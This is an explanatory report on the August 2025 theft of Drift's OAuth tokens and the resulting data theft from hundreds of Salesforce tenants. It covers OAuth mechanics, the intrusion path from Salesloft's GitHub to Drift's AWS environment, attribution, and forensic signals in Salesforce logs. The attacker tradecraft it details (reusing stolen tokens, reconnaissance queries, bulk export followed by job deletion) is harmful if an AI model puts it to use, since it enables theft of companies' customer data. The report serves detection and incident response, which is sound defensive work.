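# The 2025 Salesloft Drift OAuth token theft and the platform revocations that followed

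## Drift, its access to customer systems, and the tokens it held

In August 2025 attackers used stolen OAuth tokens, credentials that let one online service act inside another without a password, to copy data from the Salesforce systems of hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, and the attackers took them from the cloud systems behind it. Salesloft, an American maker of sales software, owned Drift. The stolen records included contact details, sales accounts and the text of support requests. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce. Google later cut Drift's access to Google Workspace mailboxes, Salesforce disabled further connections, and on 5 September Salesloft took Drift offline.

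Google's threat intelligence group (GTIG) tracks the attackers as UNC6395. Its advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the Salesforce thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, Austin Larsen of GTIG put the number of potentially affected organisations at over 700, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Larsen's figure is an upper estimate based on what GTIG knew in late August, because it counts possible victims rather than confirmed thefts.

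### What Drift did and what it connected to

Drift's customers were mostly companies that sell to other companies. A customer added a short piece of JavaScript to its web pages to give visitors a chat window where they could reach its sales staff. If no salesperson was free, a bot joined the conversation and booked a meeting, according to Drift's description of its browser extension in Google's Chrome store. By late 2023 Drift was also selling "Bionic Chatbots", which used AI to guide buyers. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that lost data in the theft, used Drift to let visitors to its website contact the company (Cloudflare, 2025).

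The sales staff who followed up these chats worked in Salesforce, the database in which many companies keep their customer records. Each company has its own system there, called a tenant. According to Drift's *Salesforce Integration* page, Drift created a new record in the company's tenant when a stranger started a chat. If the visitor was already known, Drift added the transcript to the existing lead, contact or sales opportunity, with timestamps and the names of both parties. Drift therefore needed standing permission to look up and change records with no employee present.

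At Cloudflare, at least, Drift's Salesforce permission covered more than the leads, contacts and opportunities described on Drift's page. The attackers copied the text of Cloudflare's cases, which are Salesforce's records of support requests and include whatever customers and staff typed.

Drift Email, a separate feature, needed access to mailboxes so it could sort the replies to marketing campaigns. It grew out of Siftrock, a product that Drift bought in 2018. A large campaign brings back many out-of-office notes and unsubscribe requests, along with a few replies from interested people. Drift told its customers that the feature sent the human replies to the right salesperson and searched the automatic ones for job changes and phone numbers. HubSpot's *Drift Email* page lists connections to Gmail and Outlook for reading the inbox where replies arrive.

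Drift also connected to Slack, the workplace messaging service, to Pardot, a marketing tool, and to other products that each customer chose. Some of these connections used OAuth, and others used an API key, a fixed credential that a customer creates in one product and pastes into another. API keys are separate from the OAuth grant, so the two were handled differently in August. In its *Trust Center* notices, Clari/Salesloft said that it was handling the OAuth connections itself and told customers to revoke their API keys directly in each outside product.

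Drift had been part of Salesloft for about eighteen months when the tokens were stolen. The investment firm Vista Equity Partners invested in Drift in September 2021 (Latham & Watkins, 2021) and took a majority stake in Salesloft a few months later, at a valuation of US$2.3 billion (DLA Piper, 2022). Salesloft (2024) announced its purchase of Drift on 13 February 2024 and said the combined company had nearly 6,000 customers.

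### One OAuth grant, step by step

OAuth is the open standard behind most "connect your account" buttons. It replaced the practice of giving outside applications a user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this practice. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and gained far more access than it needed. The user could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it. A break-in at any one application exposed the password and all the data it protected.

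Under OAuth the user gives each application its own permission, the OAuth grant, and the application receives credentials that are good for that grant alone. Salesforce keeps a record of each outside application that may connect, with its permissions and token rules, and calls this record a connected app. The reconnection instructions that Salesloft gave to Drift administrators in August 2025 fit the standard's authorization-code procedure, which for Drift and Salesforce would run as follows:

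1. An administrator at the customer company opens Drift's settings and chooses to connect Salesforce. The browser goes to Salesforce's own login page, where the administrator signs in, with a second factor if the company requires one, and approves Drift's request. Drift never sees the password.
2. Salesforce sends the browser back to Drift with a short-lived code that works once. Drift's server presents the code to Salesforce and proves its own identity with a client secret, a credential that belongs to Drift as an application. Salesforce's reply contains an access token and a refresh token.
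3. Drift stores both tokens on its servers. In this arrangement, Hardt notes, the person who gave consent has no access to the tokens.
4. Whenever Drift wants to read or change a record, it attaches the access token to the request. Salesforce checks that the token has not expired and that it covers the data in question, and then returns the record.

The administrator takes part only in the first step. Everything after it happens between two companies' servers, possibly for years.

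### Expiry, refresh and the client secret

An access token is meant to be short-lived. In Salesforce, how long it lasts depends on a session timeout, after which requests with the token return an error. Drift then uses the refresh token, whose only purpose is to obtain new access tokens, so no one has to log in again. Salesforce's *Understanding the OAuth Refresh Token Process* explains that the application sends Salesforce the refresh token and the application's own client identifier and client secret, and receives a new access token.

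The refresh token can last much longer. By default, it stays valid until a user or administrator revokes it, according to an older edition of Salesforce's *Manage OAuth Access Policies for a Connected App*. Administrators can instead set a fixed lifetime or have the token expire after a period without use. In guidance on its command-line tool, Salesforce has recommended a limit of 90 days or less for refresh tokens and 15 minutes for access tokens. Expiring the refresh token does not affect an access token already in use, which stays valid until its session times out.

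A thief's access therefore depends on which credentials he holds. An access token alone is enough to read data until it expires. A refresh token should be useless without the client secret, because Hardt requires the platform to check, wherever it can authenticate the application, that the refresh token belongs to the application presenting it. With both the refresh token and the client secret, a thief can produce new access tokens for as long as the grant lasts. Changing the client secret therefore makes every stolen refresh token for that application unusable at once, and Hardt recommends it as much faster than revoking them one at a time.

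Salesloft's summary of the investigation does not specify which combination of credentials the attackers had. It mentions secrets stolen from environment variables (settings a program reads when it starts) but does not list the secrets. According to Cloudflare's logs, the attackers logged in to its tenant on 12, 13, 16 and 17 August. Long-lived access tokens, the ability to refresh access tokens, or continued access to Drift's store would each explain these repeated logins.

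Revocation means making existing tokens invalid. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request that an application can send to the platform to cancel a token and, where applicable, other tokens from the same grant. Revocation does not by itself prevent the platform from issuing new tokens. An administrator can restore the connection by repeating the consent procedure, as Salesloft asked Drift's administrators to do on 20 August. If the platform disables the integration, the application cannot connect at all, and nobody can obtain new tokens for it or use old ones.

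### Why multi-factor login did not help

Multi-factor login protects the sign-in, which happens in step 1 of the procedure above. Passing it produces the access token. When Salesforce later receives a request with a valid token, no person is present to provide a second factor, and requiring one would defeat the purpose of the grant, which is to let Drift work unattended.

Hardt states that the basic OAuth standard also gives the data server no way to confirm that whoever presents a token is the application that received it. An application uses the common type, the bearer token, by including it in the request. A platform can add checks, for instance by accepting requests only from known network addresses. Without them, a copied token works as well from an attacker's rented server as from Drift's own, and the requests look like Drift's normal activity.

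In SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), Jared Atkinson, the security firm's chief technology officer, distinguishes passwords from tokens. A password has to be entered at a login, where companies have placed most of their identity controls. A token is issued after the login succeeds, so anyone who steals it bypasses those controls. SpecterOps sells software for mapping this kind of exposure, and Atkinson labels parts of his reconstruction as informed speculation, but the OAuth standard supports him on this point.

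### One store, hundreds of tenants

Each customer's grant was separate, and Salesforce kept the tenants apart as it should, so a token for Cloudflare's tenant could not open anyone else's. But Drift had to hold a working token for every customer it served, so the separation between customers also depended on the security of Drift's own systems. Tyler McLellan of GTIG told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft had let the attackers reach the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The attackers then used a Python tool to automate the theft from one tenant after another.

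That explains how a campaign of about ten days could touch so many companies without the attackers having to trick each company's staff or find a flaw in Salesforce. As Atkinson puts it, customers who enabled Drift had extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, mostly without thinking of it in those terms. Clicking "connect" made the security of a company's customer records depend on how well Salesloft guarded its servers, though the administrator would have seen it as a decision about one chat tool.

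OAuth limited some of the damage because Drift held no Salesforce passwords for the attackers to steal, and responders could cancel Drift's access without making every employee at every customer choose a new password. But OAuth did not solve the older problem of an intermediary holding many customers' credentials in one place.

The attackers' intrusion began in Salesloft's code repositories, and they went on to take credentials from the service behind Drift's chat agent. Salesloft, GTIG and Cloudflare have each published an account of the incident, and none reports that anyone manipulated Drift's AI model or extracted data through its chat window. The theft had little to do with Drift being an AI product, since an ordinary contact form with the same standing access to Salesforce would have needed much the same tokens.

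### Events from March to September 2025

The dates come from Clari/Salesloft, Larsen and colleagues, Cloudflare and, for the restored Salesloft connection, TechTarget's *News brief*.

- **22 March:** The intrusion begins.
- **March to June:** The attackers access Salesloft's GitHub account and download code.
- **8 to 18 August:** The attackers copy data from customers' Salesforce tenants.
- **9 August:** The attackers use Drift Email tokens to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts.
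- **20 August:** Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens.
- **23 August:** Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare.
- **26 August:** GTIG publishes its advisory.
- **28 August:** GTIG extends its warning to all Drift integrations and confirms the theft of Drift Email tokens.
- **5 September:** Salesloft takes Drift offline.
- **6 September:** Salesloft publishes the first findings of Mandiant, Google's incident response firm.
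- **By 8 September:** Salesforce restores the Salesloft integration and keeps Drift disabled.
- **16 September:** Salesloft brings Drift back online.
- **30 September:** Mandiant concludes its investigation.

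## How the attackers reached the tokens at Salesloft

On 22 March 2025, more than four months before the first known theft from a customer, the attackers entered Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where programmers store and edit source code. They later entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing service that hosted Drift, and took the tokens.

Nearly everything publicly known about how the attackers reached the tokens comes from Salesloft. Mandiant did the forensic work, but Charles Carmakal, chief technology officer of its consulting arm, said early on that it would be up to Salesloft to publish the root cause, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Clari/Salesloft issued a brief update on 6 September and a brief final summary after Mandiant finished on 30 September.

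Salesloft's update and final summary also give different dates for when Mandiant started, 28 August and 26 August respectively. Krebs on Security dates the public announcement to 27 August, which fits the earlier date better. Perhaps Mandiant began work before the two companies signed a contract, but Salesloft has not explained the difference. On either date, Mandiant started about a week after Salesloft detected the problem on 20 August. Salesloft first said that day, before Mandiant had investigated, that the problem did not affect customers without the Salesforce connection, which turned out to be wrong.

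### From the code repositories to Drift's cloud

According to the 6 September update, the attackers had access to the GitHub account from March to June. They downloaded content from several repositories, where GitHub stores each project's code and history. They also added a guest user and set up workflows.

Source code can show an intruder how a product works and which other systems it connects to, and it sometimes contains credentials that programmers left in it. A guest user gives the intruder a second way in, which may still work if the company closes the first. A workflow is a list of commands that GitHub runs automatically, for instance to test new code and install it on the company's servers. Workflows often need credentials for those servers, so an intruder who can add a workflow may be able to use it to steal the credentials. Salesloft has not said what the attackers' workflows did.

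During the same months, the attackers explored the Salesloft and Drift application environments. Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in the Salesloft environment, and its later searches of the company's endpoints, production systems and email platform found no sign of compromise. The attackers got further in Drift, where they entered the AWS environment and obtained OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

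Salesloft did not say when the attackers entered AWS or copied the tokens. The attackers must have had working tokens by 8 August, when the Salesforce thefts began. The last GitHub access that Salesloft reported was in June, more than a month before the first theft, and there is no public account of what the attackers did in between.

According to the final summary, the attackers made API calls (requests from one program to another) through anonymising proxies and through Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers to hide its origin. They used Salesloft's GitHub personal access tokens to explore and to list the secrets, or credentials, they could reach. A personal access token is a string that a GitHub user creates so that a script can act with that user's permissions. A thief can use it without logging in, much as the attackers later used Drift's OAuth tokens. The attackers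 also copied code repositories and secrets held in environment variables, where programmers commonly put database passwords and cloud keys to keep them out of the code.

A natural reading is that one of these secrets opened AWS. Salesloft has never said so.

### The gap between GitHub and AWS

How the attackers first got into GitHub is also unknown. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* noted in September that Salesloft had not explained it, and the final summary did not either. The attackers may have used a stolen personal access token, or they may have found the tokens after getting in some other way. During the clean-up, Salesloft and Mandiant stopped allowing access to GitHub through personal access tokens or by outside collaborators, which suggests that they regarded both as weak points.

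The most detailed public reconstruction of the step from GitHub to AWS is by Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps. He starts from what he calls the clean source principle, that anything a system's security depends on must be as trustworthy as the system itself. In his account, Salesloft kept the credentials for deploying its software in GitHub, so anyone who controlled GitHub could take over AWS. AWS held the OAuth tokens, which gave access to customers' Salesforce tenants.

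Atkinson argues that companies miss such chains because they review permissions one system at a time. An employee who can read a repository containing an AWS key can also act as whatever AWS role the key unlocks, and a thief who steals the employee's GitHub access gets both kinds of access. A review of GitHub alone would show only that the employee can read the repository, which looks harmless. Atkinson traces the Drift path from a GitHub user to an AWS role, then to a Salesforce user and a Salesforce record.

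Atkinson goes beyond Mandiant's published findings by stating that AWS access keys stored in the repositories made the move possible and that Salesloft's deployment processes were using those keys. Salesloft mentions no AWS keys in its accounts of the incident. Atkinson warned at the start of his article that he would add informed speculation, but he presents this detail as fact. He was writing on 24 September, before Mandiant had finished.

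The final summary gives his version some support. Salesloft listed rotating "secrets found in code" among its remedial work, so at least some credentials were in the repositories. But the AWS credentials could instead have been in the stolen environment variables, and the attackers could have extracted them with one of their own workflows. A company that checks its own exposure by searching its code for keys would catch the weakness that Atkinson describes but miss credentials that exist only in its deployment system's settings.

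It is also unclear how Drift stored the tokens. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reported that Salesloft had not explained why the tokens were in the cloud environment, or whether they belonged to individual customers or to Salesloft's own connections with outside platforms. Drift had to keep tokens somewhere to work unattended. Salesloft's reference to tokens for "Drift customers' technology integrations" and the logins that Cloudflare found in its tenant both suggest that the tokens were the customers' own. It is not known whether Drift encrypted them or, if it did, whether it kept the decryption key in the same place, where an intruder could have found it.

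### Whether the attackers had Drift's client secret

A stolen refresh token should be useless without Drift's client secret, so the attackers' options depended on whether they had taken that as well.

If the attackers had the secret, they could have worked from their own computers for weeks without returning to Drift's systems, where someone might notice them. Otherwise, they would have had to finish before the stolen access tokens expired, or stay inside AWS and copy new ones as Drift obtained them.

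The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the attackers stole the client secret. In an article on Microsoft's July 2026 research into Salesforce intrusions, The Hacker News reported that the attackers stole refresh tokens along with other OAuth tokens. Mandiant found that they had also copied secrets from environment variables, where client secrets are often kept. In its notice about taking Drift offline on 5 September, Salesloft said it had rotated all the client keys it managed centrally, and that this had invalidated the affected tokens and prevented re-entry. Salesloft may have done this because it knew the keys were stolen or because it could not rule that out.

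It was safer for the responders to assume that the attackers had the client secret. Cancelling a refresh token stops its use whether or not the attackers have the secret. But if they have it and Salesloft doesn't change it, they can immediately use any refresh token they steal later.

### The sixteen days after the first revocation

That last possibility has some support, because Salesloft dates the end of the intrusion to 5 September, 16 days after it first revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens. Salesloft has not said what, if anything, the attackers did during those days.

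Every administrator who reconnected Drift to Salesforce after 20 August, as Salesloft had asked, put new tokens on Drift's servers. If the attackers could still read the tokens stored there, they could have taken the new ones too.

No published evidence shows that the attackers were still inside Drift's AWS environment after the revocation. Clari/Salesloft reported in late August that it saw no sign of continuing malicious activity, but Mandiant had barely started its investigation by then, if it had started at all. Cloudflare observed nothing from the attackers after 17 August, and the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) states that the revocation ended their access to victims' Salesforce systems through the Drift connection. Both findings concern customers' systems and don't show whether the attackers still had access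 to Drift's own environment.

Mandiant may have chosen 5 September because Salesloft took Drift offline that day, making access impossible. The last sighting of the attackers could be much earlier, so the date may be less alarming than it looks. Salesloft could resolve this by publishing the date of that sighting. Without it, an assessor can date the containment of Drift itself, as distinct from the end of the known Salesforce thefts, only to 5 September.

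### Who the attackers were

Google gives a "UNC" number, short for "uncategorized", to a set of intrusions that it has not yet matched to a known group. It calls this set UNC6395, and Cloudflare calls the same activity GRUB1. The two labels are matched on technical traces, since Larsen and colleagues list the same two rented servers as Cloudflare and the same custom tool, which identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". The FBI published the same 20 network addresses as Google. Eighteen of these are Tor exit nodes, which many unrelated people use, so they help a company spot suspicious traffic but reveal almost nothing about who sent it.

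One claim of a link to China is poorly supported. Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025) reported that Google had tied UNC6395 to a likely China-based actor, based on its database queries and its use of stolen tokens to collect credentials. Google did not name a country in its advisory. Both activities did occur, but criminals anywhere could have carried them out.

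The claims by ShinyHunters deserve more attention. ShinyHunters is an extortion group whose membership shifts and whose name has been in use since 2020. In 2025, people using the name were already extorting companies over Salesforce data. The group that Google calls UNC6040 had obtained that data by phoning employees and persuading them to approve a malicious app. The FBI treats UNC6040 and UNC6395 as separate groups that used different methods to get in, and it describes extortion emails in the name of ShinyHunters only among UNC6040's victims.

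ShinyHunters claimed the Drift theft in late August and then denied targeting Salesforce support cases, according to teiss, a security news site. The attackers did take support cases from Cloudflare. A Telegram channel called "Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters 4.0" opened on 28 August and repeatedly claimed the attack without offering proof. Its name combines ShinyHunters with two other groups. Austin Larsen of GTIG told Krebs on Security that he saw no compelling evidence for the claim, and that the channel's most active members seemed to know only what the press had reported.

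Dissent (2025), in *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks*, reports that in mid-September the group told the news site BleepingComputer it had found the OAuth tokens by scanning Salesloft's source code with TruffleHog, an open-source tool that searches for credentials, and had then taken the records from 760 companies. The group also supplied a text file listing source code folders from the breached repository, according to ITPro's *The Salesloft hackers claim they have 1.5 billion compromised Salesforce records*.

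Much of the group's account was already public. Cloudflare had reported on 2 September that the attackers used TruffleHog, and Salesloft had disclosed the GitHub intrusion four days later. Larsen had told reporters, including The Record's (*Salesloft*), that Google knew of at least 700 victims. The account also conflicts with Mandiant's finding that the attackers obtained the tokens from AWS, unless the group left out a step. The folder list is the group's best evidence, because an outsider would have struggled to invent a correct one, but Salesloft has not publicly confirmed that the list is genuine.

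The case for a connection grew in November, when attackers reached Salesforce customers through Gainsight, another software supplier. ShinyHunters claimed to have entered Gainsight with secrets from the Drift theft, according to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team. Gainsight had acknowledged in September that it was a Drift victim. The Hacker News reported that GTIG attributed the Gainsight campaign to affiliates of ShinyHunters. If the group's claim is true, its members had data from the Drift theft by the autumn, but they could have bought or received it from whoever broke into Salesloft.

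Some writers no longer separate the groups. A later Krebs on Security article (2025), about the October threats to extort Drift's victims, explains Google's several UNC labels by describing Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters as a merger of three gangs whose members share chat channels. This makes a link to the Drift theft plausible but does not identify who entered Salesloft's GitHub account in March. In July 2026 The Hacker News still called the attackers UNC6395 and GRUB1, and it cautioned that the identities in these campaigns overlap and that people claim them opportunistically.

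## Recognising the theft in Salesforce logs

Salesforce treated anyone holding a Drift token as Drift, so its logs of the theft show only successful logins and requests from an approved application, with no wrong passwords or malware. An investigator has to look for requests that Drift would not have made, or that came from an IP address Drift would not have used.

Unusual activity is easier to spot in a chat agent's account than in a person's. Salesforce says anomaly detection works best when behaviour is consistent and predictable, and Drift mostly looked up visitors and saved their chats. The incident response firm Mitiga reported in *ShinyHunters and UNC6395* (2025) that Drift had its own user account in Salesforce and that the attackers worked through it without trying to hide. But some customers seem to have connected Drift through an employee's account. Emma Foulger of the security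 firm Darktrace describes, in *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (2026), a Drift login under an account whose user was active from another location at the time. Investigators at such a company must first separate Drift's requests from the employee's.

### What Salesforce logs, and who can read it

Some of Salesforce's activity logs come with an ordinary licence. Others require Event Monitoring, a paid add-on that Salesforce also sells as part of its Shield security package. Salesforce's *Access and Use Your Event Log Files* and the company's reference pages for each log describe the licensing terms in 2026, and some details may have differed in August 2025.

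| Log | What it shows about the use of a Drift token | What the customer needs | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login History | Address, application, type of OAuth login, success or failure | Ordinary licence and permission to view it | Six months |
| API Total Usage file | Address, connected app, path and object requested, and whether the request was to read or delete | Ordinary licence, Enterprise edition or higher | 24 hours |
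| REST API file | Address, connected app, path, rows processed, size of the response | Event Monitoring | Up to a year |
| Unique Query file | Text of the query, but no address | Event Monitoring | Up to a year |
| Bulk API 2.0 file | Each stage of an export job, its address and the number of records | Event Monitoring | Up to a year |
| Real-time API event | Full query, user agent and identifiers of the records returned | Event Monitoring, with storage switched on beforehand | Up to six months |

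Salesforce's documentation is inconsistent about the last row. An older edition of the *ApiEvent* page lists either Shield or the Event Monitoring add-on as sufficient, while *Learn the Core Concepts of Event Monitoring* states that real-time monitoring needs a further licence. The default retention for the paid files is now a year, up from 30 days in an earlier edition of the documentation.

The free API log could show Drift's app listing every object in the tenant from an unfamiliar IP address, and later sending a delete request. But Salesforce produces each log file the day after the events and keeps it for 24 hours. On that schedule, the files covering the thefts of 8 to 18 August had expired by about 20 August, when Salesloft first announced a problem. Only customers who routinely downloaded the files would still have had them.

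Customers without the add-on can ask Salesforce to retrieve certain logs from up to 30 days back, and a customer who buys it after an incident can query some of the previous 30 days. If the same limit applied in 2025, logs of the first thefts could be retrieved only until 7 September. Salesforce stores real-time events only if the customer has already turned storage on, so they cannot be recovered afterwards. Larsen and colleagues also advised customers to open a support case to obtain the attackers' queries, which suggests that Salesforce held records some customers could not read themselves.

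### Where the requests came from

In early September, Clari/Salesloft told companies whose products connected to Drift that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of IP addresses. It told them to treat any successful connection that used a Drift token from another address as suspect. An investigator can do the same check in Login History, which every Salesforce customer has, by comparing the addresses of the Drift application's logins with the list.

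Checking log entries against Drift's own addresses works better than searching for known malicious ones, because an attacker can rent a new server in minutes. Salesloft published the same 20 malicious addresses as Google. Two were rented servers, 44.215.108.109 at AWS and 208.68.36.90 at the cloud host DigitalOcean, and the rest were Tor exit nodes. Since Drift ran on AWS, an AWS address would not have looked odd to anyone without the exact addresses.

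An attacker could pass Salesloft's test only by sending requests through Drift's own servers. These attackers had been inside Drift's AWS environment, so they may have been able to do this, but nobody has reported that they did.

Drift had no evident reason to use Tor, so a Drift login through a Tor exit node is close to conclusive evidence of the theft. Mitiga's investigators first noticed the campaign before it became public, when they saw Tor traffic reaching Salesforce through an app called Drift. They then had to work out what Drift was and whether the customer had authorised it. Larsen and colleagues recommended searching for every Tor exit node, not just the 18 on their list.

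The absence of Tor addresses shows much less than their presence. The only addresses Cloudflare reported seeing were those of the two rented servers, and both of the cases that Foulger describes in detail began at the DigitalOcean address. A rule that looked only for Tor would have missed all three cases. Where the attackers did use Tor, investigators cannot identify who was behind it from Login History. According to Salesforce's *LoginHistory*, the log stores the address of the proxy that reached Salesforce, and its field for a forwarded address stays empty for OAuth logins.

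Login History could also help show whether the attackers had Drift's client secret, which is still unknown. It distinguishes several types of OAuth login, and the label "OAuth Refresh Token" on the attackers' logins would suggest that they had the secret. Hundreds of customers could have checked this in their own tenants, but neither Cloudflare nor Foulger reports which label appeared. Login History is kept for six months, so the entries for August 2025 would have expired in February 2026 unless customers saved them.

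### User-agent strings

A user agent is a short text with which a program identifies itself when it sends a request. Larsen and colleagues list four from the campaign but label only two as malicious, Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0 and Salesforce-CLI/1.0. The other two, python-requests/2.32.4 and Python/3.11 aiohttp/3.12.15, are the defaults of common Python libraries, which many legitimate scripts also use. Salesloft's notices omit Salesforce-CLI/1.0, so a customer who relied on them alone could have missed some requests. Cloudflare also lists TruffleHog as a user agent.

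The user agent is the weakest of these signals because an attacker can change it with one line of code. The attackers left a name like "Multi-Org-Fetcher" in place, which suggests they weren't trying hard to blend in.

Many customers could not have searched for these user-agent strings. The free API log has no user-agent field, and according to Salesforce, the paid REST API log stores only a numeric code. Datadog's *Mapping out your unknown* (2026), a guide to searching Salesforce logs, warns that login records contain only part of the string and that Salesforce enters 9999 when it has not captured one. The full text appears in the real-time API event, so a search of the other logs may find nothing simply because they never recorded it.

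### Requests that come before an export

Companies add their own objects and fields to Salesforce's standard ones, so even with a valid token the attackers did not know how each company had arranged its data. They began by asking Salesforce for a list of objects. They then requested the schema of the case object, which gives the names and types of its fields, and counted the records in the main tables. Larsen and colleagues saw a series of counts covering accounts, opportunities, users and cases. At Cloudflare the attackers also looked up the tenant's API limits, which cap how many requests applications can make.

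Cloudflare believes they checked the limits to avoid detection. They may also have wanted to make sure that the export would not fail halfway.

The REST API log shows the paths of these requests, and the real-time API event shows the full count queries. The free API log should also show the requests for the object list, the schema and the limits. Legitimate integrations also read schemas and check limits, so a single request is weak evidence of theft, but several within seconds of a login from an unfamiliar address are much stronger evidence. An alert should ignore the version number in the path, since the attackers used API version 58.0 at Cloudflare and 57.0 in Foulger's cases.

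The attackers could have skipped the counts and the limits check without losing much, and the schema too if they wanted only standard fields. One of the sample queries that Salesloft published selects only the identifier, description, subject and comments of cases.

The Unique Query log, which records the text of queries, has no address field, so an investigator has to start from a suspicious entry in the login log. That entry contains a login key, a code that Salesforce attaches to all the events of one login session, and searching the other logs for the key finds the queries. Salesforce warns against relying on the identifier of a single request, because a program may split one operation into several requests. In its worked example, a fictional intruder's update of 593 contacts appears in the log as three requests.

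### Bulk jobs and their deletion

The attackers copied Cloudflare's cases with Bulk API 2.0, a Salesforce service that runs large queries in the background and holds the results until the application collects them. Salesforce's *Bulk API 2.0 Event Type* describes a log that adds an entry whenever a job changes state, including when it starts, finishes or is deleted. Each entry has fields for the address, the type of object and the number of records, but none for the text of the query. Salesforce does not yet fill in the field for the size of the result.

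A bulk export is a strong warning sign in an application that deals with one website visitor at a time. An attacker can avoid a bulk export by running ordinary queries in smaller portions, though this takes longer and produces more requests. The samples from Google and Salesloft include queries capped at 10,000 and 2,000 records. An alert on the total number of records an application reads in a day would cover both methods, but an attacker who worked slowly enough could stay below the threshold.

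A deleted job is another clue, but it appears only after the data has been taken. In Foulger's second case, on 18 August, the attackers logged in, read the case schema, started a bulk job and sent a delete request, all within one minute. Darktrace's software suggested disabling the account, but the customer had set it to wait for manual confirmation. Automatic disabling would probably not have saved the data either, because the delete request helped trigger the suggestion. To stop an attack this fast, the software would have had to act on the login alone.

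### Cloudflare's timeline, 9 to 17 August

The attackers moved much more slowly at Cloudflare, which published its log entries to the second.

| Time (UTC) | What the attackers did | Time left before the bulk export |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August, 11:51:13 | Tried a Cloudflare customer's API token, which failed | 7 days 23 hours |
| 12 August, 22:14:08 | Logged in to Salesforce and listed its objects one second later | 4 days 13 hours |
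| 13 August, 19:33:02 | Logged in, listed the objects again, read the case schema and ran a broad query on cases | 3 days 16 hours |
| 14 August, 00:17:40 | Counted accounts, contacts and users | 3 days 11 hours |
| 14 August, 04:34:39 | Queried the history of the staff teams working on cases | 3 days 7 hours |
| 14 August, 11:09:14 | Checked whether this was a live or a test system, queried up to 20 active users and looked up the API limits | 3 days |
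| 16 August, 19:26:37 | Logged in and counted the cases 91 seconds later | 15 hours 45 minutes |
| 17 August, 11:11:23 | Logged in from a new address and counted the cases again | 33 seconds |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 | Began the bulk export, which ended at 11:15:18 | None |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | Deleted the export job | None |

The export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. The attackers deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished, 4 minutes and 19 seconds after logging in. Before that login, they had spent more than four days studying Cloudflare's tenant, with a break between 14 and 16 August. Cloudflare says the break lasted nearly 48 hours, but its own table shows about 56.

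In its narrative of the failed check on 9 August, Cloudflare says the attackers sent the token to Salesforce's API, but in its table it says they tested it against a Cloudflare customer's account. The table is almost certainly right, because the request path belongs to Cloudflare's own token verification service. Cloudflare does not know where the token came from but suggests that the attackers may have found it in the data of another Drift customer. If so, the attackers were already searching stolen records for credentials a day after the first known theft.

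It is also unclear when case data first left Cloudflare. In its narrative, Cloudflare writes that the attackers stole customer data from cases on 13 August. Its table lists the query they ran that evening as reconnaissance, although the query returned an unusually large amount of data. The attackers may therefore have taken some records more than three days before the main export.

### Where an alert could have fired

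On its own, the failed token check would have been hard to act on because it was a single request with an invalid token. It became significant three days later, when the same address appeared in Salesforce.

The login on 12 August was Cloudflare's best opportunity to detect the attack. It came from an IP address that Drift did not use, and the attackers requested a list of every object one second later. The login was also the only warning in the Salesforce logs before the attackers first queried cases, 21 hours and 19 minutes later. To catch it, Cloudflare would have needed Drift's list of IP addresses, or a record of where Drift normally connected from, before the attack began.

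How early an alert could have fired depends on which log files it used. According to Salesforce's *Using Event Monitoring*, events usually reach the hourly files after three to six hours, while the daily files take at least a day. An alert based on the hourly files could have fired by about 04:15 on 13 August, well before the first query on cases. One based on the daily files would have come too late for that query but early enough to prevent the bulk export.

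The requests of 13 and 14 August gave several more chances to detect the intrusion, with at least three days to spare before the export. By 16 August, the daily log files would have arrived too late to give warning. The hourly files could have shown that evening's login and count by about 01:30 on 17 August, nearly ten hours before the export, but 17 August was a Sunday, so someone would have had to be on call to respond.

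For the final login the attackers switched from the AWS server to the one at DigitalOcean, so blocking only the first address would not have stopped them. The new address could have set off an alert, but only an automatic rule could have responded within 33 seconds. Salesforce sells a feature called Transaction Security that can block some real-time events, including certain API queries, when they break a rule the customer has set.

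None of these signals led Cloudflare to act, and it learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August. It has not said which logs its security team was watching at the time. It advises other companies that logs of traffic between outside services are difficult to capture but essential for security teams.

### What the deletion removed, and what the logs never held

The attackers deleted the export job, removing what Cloudflare calls the primary evidence. But Salesforce keeps its activity logs separately from the jobs, and customers and their applications cannot edit or remove individual log entries. Deleting a bulk job also adds a record of the deletion to the Bulk API 2.0 log. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from "residual logs", which it does not name, and Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the deletions elsewhere in the campaign had not affected the logs.

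That protection has limits. A user with enough permission can delete an entire log file, though nobody has reported that the attackers tried. Salesforce also warns that the files are not a system of record and may have gaps after an outage or a move between data centres. Finding no suspicious entries is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that nothing happened. Copying the logs to a separate system as they appear makes that evidence stronger.

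Even complete logs may not show exactly what the attackers took. Avalara, a tax software company, discovered on 27 August that it was affected. It asked Salesforce about the searches in its tenant, and Salesforce replied that its logging could not recreate the exact results the attackers would have seen.

Cloudflare's reconstruction is consistent with this. Cloudflare could establish which requests the attackers had made, when, and against which object, but Avalara wanted to know what data those requests returned. Most of the logs record the request and perhaps the number of records, but not their contents, and customers may have since changed or deleted some of those records.

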